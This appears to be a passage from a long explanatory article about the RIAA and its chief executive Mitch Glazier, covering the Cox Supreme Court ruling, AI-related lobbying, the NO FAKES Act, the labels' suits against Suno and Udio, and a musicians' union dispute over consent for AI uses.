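In May 2020 the Copyright Office concluded that notice and takedown had tilted too far towards online services, as the labels had long argued, but Congress did not rewrite the rules. That October the RIAA made GitHub, a code-sharing site, remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, saying that the program broke YouTube's technical protection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation disputed this and pointed out that the program had many lawful uses. GitHub restored it within a month.

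The labels' most valuable case was against Cox. Universal, Sony, Warner and other copyright owners sued it in 2018, saying it ignored more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music. Their evidence included a message in which a manager responsible for piracy complaints told his team to "F the DMCA". In December 2019 a jury awarded them $1 billion for just over 10,000 works, or nearly $100,000 each. In 2024 an appeals court ordered a new trial on damages but still held Cox liable for contributing to the infringement.

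On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that finding, and all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Mann explains in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider* that Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion allows this kind of liability only if a company intended its service to be used for infringement. Copyright owners can prove intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement, as Grokster did, or that the service has no significant lawful use. A company is not liable just because it continues to serve particular customers it knows are infringing.

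Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but objected to the reasoning. She wrote that the ruling "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence", because a provider that faces no liability for keeping repeat infringers has little reason to cut them off in return for the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's protection. If she is right, the Court has undone part of the bargain that Glazier's subcommittee helped make in 1998.

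Glazier said he was disappointed and called the decision "narrow", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*. He argued that it applies only to companies that do not copy, host or publish infringing material themselves, and do not control or induce the infringement. His reading has some support, because the Court did not decide when a company is liable for its own copying or for infringement that it controls and profits from. But the test for contributory liability also applies to companies other than internet providers. Some lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Will Also Benefit From ISPs' High Court Copyright Win* (2026) said the test would be a nearly insurmountable obstacle to suing other platforms too. X, which hosts its users' posts, quickly cited the ruling in its defence against music publishers.

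The effect on internet providers was immediate. TorrentFreak's *Record Labels Drop Piracy Lawsuits Against Altice and Verizon* reported that in April the labels dropped their suits against Verizon, where potential damages exceeded $2.6 billion, and Altice, where they exceeded $1.6 billion. The labels cannot file those claims again. The Supreme Court also told a lower court to reconsider a case against Grande Communications, in which a jury had awarded $46.7 million. Later in the year another provider, RCN, asked a judge to dismiss what it called the last major-label suit of this kind.

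The remaining option is Congress, and Glazier responded to the ruling by urging policymakers to look closely at its effects. Within weeks, the RIAA was lobbying on "platform accountability for copyright." In the autumn, members of both chambers introduced bills to let courts order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites, according to Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy*, reviving an idea that had failed in 2012.

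## How AI became central to the RIAA's work

Five of the nine copyright topics on which the RIAA lobbied in the spring of 2026 concerned AI, and one was platform accountability. When Glazier became chief executive in 2019, none of its copyright topics concerned AI. Lobbyists must report their topics to Congress every quarter, and the table compares the RIAA's *Lobbying Reports* for early 2019, spring 2022 and spring 2026. All three list Glazier as a lobbyist.

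| Copyright topic | January–March 2019 | April–June 2022 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piracy and enforcement | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Online platforms | Platform accountability | Platform accountability, DMCA, SMART Copyright Act | Platform accountability, DMCA |
| Radio royalties | Performance right, Local Radio Freedom Act | American Music Fairness Act, Local Radio Freedom Act | None |
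| Running the copyright system | Music Modernization Act, Copyright Office IT | Copyright Office modernization | None |
| AI | None | None | AI in general, NO FAKES Act (2025 and 2026 versions), TRAIN Act, CLEAR Act |

The NO FAKES Act would give every person a federal right over digital replicas, meaning realistic computer-made imitations of their voice or likeness. The other two bills deal with the works used to train AI models. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether a developer trained on their work, and the CLEAR Act would require developers to report the copyrighted works they used.

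These filings list topics but not the hours or money spent on each, so it's unclear from them how much of Glazier's time goes to AI. The labels also haven't necessarily given up on radio royalties, even though that entry is blank. According to Legis1 (2026), Sony Music's own lobbying report for the same quarter still listed support for the American Music Fairness Act, which would make radio stations pay for recordings.

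### When the change came

The RIAA's first lobbying filing to mention AI covered July to September 2022, according to records compiled by ProPublica. The RIAA submitted it on 18 October, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That month it also warned the US Trade Representative about online services that used AI to extract vocals from recordings or to make a track resemble a famous artist's. It argued that these services infringed copyright if they had trained on its members' music.

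In March 2023 the RIAA and more than 40 other groups launched the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that wants AI developers to get permission before using artists' work, voices or likenesses. In April an anonymous producer called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with cloned vocals imitating Drake and The Weeknd. It spread widely before Universal, which releases both artists' music, got the main streaming services to remove it.

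The RIAA was already working on AI before the fake Drake song, but the song gave lobbyists an example that any member of Congress could understand. By January 2024 the RIAA was also reporting work on a House bill about cloning, the No AI FRAUD Act.

### What Glazier objects to

In an August 2024 Los Angeles Times interview, *The RIAA, villain of the Napster era, turns its sights on AI*, Glazier was asked how AI compared with file sharing and streaming. He called it "a combination of the two", saying it was as big a threat as file sharing if nobody checked its abuse, and as big an opportunity as streaming. He did not object to AI as a tool for musicians, and spoke with interest about a new Randy Travis track that used AI to recreate the country singer's voice because he can no longer sing.

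He objected to "nonconsensual generative AI", by which he meant training a model on artists' recordings without asking, or making a clone of an artist sing something the artist never sang. He also complained of dilution, saying that a company that can produce 10 million songs a day competes unfairly with the artists whose music it copied.

Consent would not prevent dilution, because a service that has paid for every recording it trained on can still flood the market. The record company at least receives a licence fee, but a new artist has to compete with the service's output either way. Glazier saw part of this problem, since he worried that streaming services would steer listeners towards AI music because it carries no royalty.

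Deezer, a French streaming service, was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by July 2026, up from about 50,000 the previous November, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). The number of uploads is a poor measure of harm to artists, though, because the count includes tracks that nobody plays.

Glazier told the newspaper that his job was "a lot more fun now" than in the Napster years. When the interviewer suggested that young fans had once sided with technology companies against the labels, Glazier said control had since passed to the tech platforms, which "are now The Man". He put record companies on the same side as fans and artists, a fair description of the fight over cloned voices but a much weaker one of the fight over AI licences.

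### A right over voice and likeness

Copyright covers a particular recording but not the voice on it, and US law expressly allows anyone to make a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one. A label can therefore sue over a copied recording but may have no copyright claim against a convincing voice clone. Many states give people some control over commercial use of their identity, but the rules vary.

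Tennessee acted first on AI with its ELVIS Act, which the governor signed in March 2024. The act added voice to the state's existing protection for names and likenesses. It also allowed claims against people who supply software made mainly to produce unauthorized imitations. Glazier spoke at the signing. He told the Los Angeles Times that country singers had been quick to speak up because their fans demand authenticity.

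The federal bill has taken longer. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) lists four versions: a draft in 2023 and bills in 2024, 2025 and 2026. According to S&P Global (2026), under the latest version a person could sue over an unauthorized replica, and a platform could be liable for hosting one it knew was unauthorized. Platforms that carry users' posts could avoid liability by promptly removing a replica when notified. The bill exempts uses such as news reporting and parody.

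Labels as well as artists would gain from the right. The 2025 version let a record company with an exclusive contract sue over a replica of its artist. It also limited a living adult's licence of the right to ten years, and a minor's to five. Glazier had told the Los Angeles Times that the RIAA worked with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA on such limits. He gave the example of a manager who offers a 14-year-old a record deal in exchange for permanent rights to the child's name and likeness.

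He testified for the bill on 21 May 2025 before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of the bill's sponsors. In the hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), he said platforms should have to take a replica down and "keep it down", so that victims didn't have to send a new notice each time a user reposted it. This requirement goes further than the notice and takedown rules of 1998 and addresses the weakness Glazier saw in them when Napster appeared.

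Glazier wanted stricter treatment when a platform had more control, for instance because its own employee uploaded the replica. For ordinary users' posts, he accepted that a platform would owe nothing if it removed the material. That concession helps explain why YouTube supported the bill. Suzana Carlos, YouTube's head of music policy, testified alongside him and said the company already accepted requests to remove unauthorized clones.

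The hearing did little to test the bill, since four of the five witnesses endorsed it and the fifth, Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, took no position in his opening statement. His evidence did support taking some action. Consumer Reports had examined six voice-cloning products and found that four had no reasonable technical means of checking that the person whose voice was being cloned had agreed.

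### The free-speech objection

Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat and another sponsor, asked Carlos about the argument that platforms would remove legitimate speech for fear of being sued. She pointed to the exemptions that Glazier had mentioned. In his written testimony, *Statement of Mitch Glazier* (2025), he said these would allow free expression to "continue to flourish".

The exemptions are a good defence in court, but they don't fully answer the objection. A platform that receives a complaint about a satirical clip has to decide whether the clip is parody. If it wrongly decides that the law protects the clip and leaves it up, it risks liability, whereas taking it down carries almost no risk. A duty to keep material down makes this worse, because a filter that recognizes a clip may not recognize that someone has reused it in a news report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to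 the 2025 bill partly on these grounds.

The 2026 version partly addresses this concern. It includes a counter-notice process for people whose posts a platform wrongly removes, according to RIAA's *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes* (2026). Glazier did not mention such a process in his written testimony the year before, although he told senators at the hearing that the bill was already "incredibly balanced".

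On 18 June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act. In RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026), Glazier said he looked forward to the bill becoming law later that year. He cited a poll in which 92% of people worried about the effects of deepfakes, though that figure does not measure support for the bill. Three Republicans, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, raised First Amendment concerns but still let it through, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026).

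On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a recorded vote but fails if one senator objects. Cruz objected, saying the bill wasn't ready and asking whether it might apply to satire from sites like The Onion or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Coons replied that the bill was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

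Cruz offered to keep working with Blackburn, so his objection may not be final. But the bill still needed to pass both chambers, and it will lapse unless both pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. In 2025, Glazier had promised the subcommittee that he would help pass it that year.

### Training and fair use

The RIAA announced the other half of its campaign in June 2024, when labels belonging to Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio. Both companies sell services that generate songs from written requests. The labels were the plaintiffs because they own the recordings. The RIAA coordinated and publicized the suits.

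Glazier said the labels had suspected that both companies trained on well-known recordings, partly because traces of them appeared in the output. The singer Jason Derulo often sings his own name at the start of a track, and one of the services had produced songs in which a voice did the same. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, responded that Suno was designed to make new music, not to "memorize and regurgitate" old songs. But in its formal answer to the suit, Suno said it had trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" that were accessible on the open internet. That left little doubt about the copying, and the main dispute became whether it was lawful.

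Suno and Udio relied on fair use. Courts assess this defence by looking at the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. AI companies say their purpose is transformative, because a model learns patterns from songs and uses them to make different songs. The labels say the copies are used to produce substitutes. The law allows imitation of a recording's sound, so the labels' best argument is about the copies made for training, whether or not any output resembles a particular track.

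Glazier also hoped the suits would show venture capitalists that it "might not be so safe" to fund services that don't get consent. Suno still raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.45 billion in November 2025, while the labels' suit was pending.

By then some labels were making deals. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno the following month. The agreements included licences for new AI music services. The labels made these decisions themselves, as the RIAA has no recordings to license. The settlements left the fair use question unresolved, and Universal and Sony were still suing Suno in September 2026.

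### The RIAA in other people's lawsuits

While its members' own cases are unresolved, the RIAA has tried to influence the law through cases about other kinds of work. In November 2025, it and the National Music Publishers' Association filed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, in its lawsuit against Ross Intelligence. Ross, a start-up, had used Westlaw's summaries of legal points to build a competing search tool. The groups argued that training on copyrighted works to create a competitor cannot be fair use.

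In late September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld a ruling against Ross. Music Business Worldwide reported that the opinion would bind trial courts in that circuit but was still under seal, so its reasoning was not yet public.

The result is of limited help to the labels. Ross's product found existing court opinions and did not generate new text, so Suno can argue that its own use is far more transformative. The Suno case is in Massachusetts and the Udio case is in New York, both outside the Third Circuit. Two federal judges in California had also ruled in June 2025, on the evidence before them, that training language models on books was fair use. But one of them accepted that flooding a market with competing works could defeat the defence in other cases, which is very close to Glazier's argument about dilution.

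The RIAA joined another brief in the large case that authors and newspapers have brought against OpenAI. According to Cooke (2026), in *Music industry intervenes in Open AI’s big legal battle*, music groups told the judge to ask why a developer needed to copy each particular work. They argued that a model takes in bluegrass to produce substitutes for it, not "to learn about language or music at large". They relied on the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against the Andy Warhol Foundation, in which the court asked whether a new work served much the same purpose as the original.

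This argument fits Suno better than OpenAI. Suno copied music to sell a service that makes music, while people use ChatGPT for many things that novels and newspapers don't do. The brief could therefore fail in the OpenAI case without defeating the labels' own suits, though a broad ruling for OpenAI would hurt them.

The case also splits the coalition behind the NO FAKES Act. OpenAI supports that bill, and the White House has recommended federal protection against unauthorized replicas. But the Justice Department has sided with OpenAI on training, telling the judge that a ruling against fair use would "severely hamper" progress. Blocking clones of real people would cost AI companies fairly little, while paying for everything they train on would cost much more. Glazier presents both as questions of consent, but he has found far more agreement on replicas than on training.

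### State laws and AI marks

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws, potentially including Tennessee's, for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Glazier welcomed the vote in a statement from the RIAA (2025), saying that federal and state governments both had "a critical role to play" in protecting creators. He blamed the proposal on "shortsighted, zero-sum game thinking from some tech companies".

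A year later the RIAA praised the NO FAKES Act for creating "one national rule". The two positions are compatible, because the ban would have blocked state protections without replacing them with a federal right. But they show that Glazier supports state laws largely as a practical measure until Congress passes something better.

The RIAA has also tried a measure that needs no legislation. On 10 July 2026, according to RIAA's *News*, it joined the global labels' federation IFPI, groups of independent labels, the Recording Academy and SAG-AFTRA in proposing two marks for individual tracks, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted", which streaming services could display to listeners. The scheme is voluntary, and anyone passing off AI-generated songs as human work has good reason not to use it. It will probably do more to tell listeners how honest artists used AI than to catch the uploads that worry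 Glazier most.

### The musicians' union asks for consent too

In October 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, the union for many of the session players on commercial recordings, turned the consent argument against the major labels. The union demanded that musicians be able to approve or refuse AI uses of their performances, and receive credit and payment when labels license them. Its president, Tino Gagliardi, accused the labels of pocketing "profits built on the backs of human artistry" while excluding working musicians. Talks on a new recording agreement with the three major labels and Disney's Hollywood Records were due to resume on 3 November.

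The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), an article on an artists' rights blog that supports the union, argues that owning a recording does not give a label every right in the performance on it. A performer may still have separate rights under a contract or under state law on the use of their identity. The article includes no reply from the labels or the RIAA.

The labels' legal position on copyright is reasonable, because session players usually work under agreements that make the label the owner of the recording, so it can license the recording without asking them again. Whether the label owes them a share of the money depends on their contracts and the negotiations. Federal law gives backing musicians a share of the digital royalties introduced in 1995, but no comparable federal rule covers money from AI licences.

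The NO FAKES Act wouldn't do much for most of these players either. It protects a person's voice and visual likeness, so a singer could object to a clone, but a drummer whose playing helped train a model would probably have no claim.

The union's dispute is with the record companies, because they employ the musicians and sign the AI licences, while the RIAA does neither. But Glazier condemned Suno and Udio in 2024 for exploiting an artist's work "without consent or pay", and the union is now asking the RIAA's members to meet the same standard.
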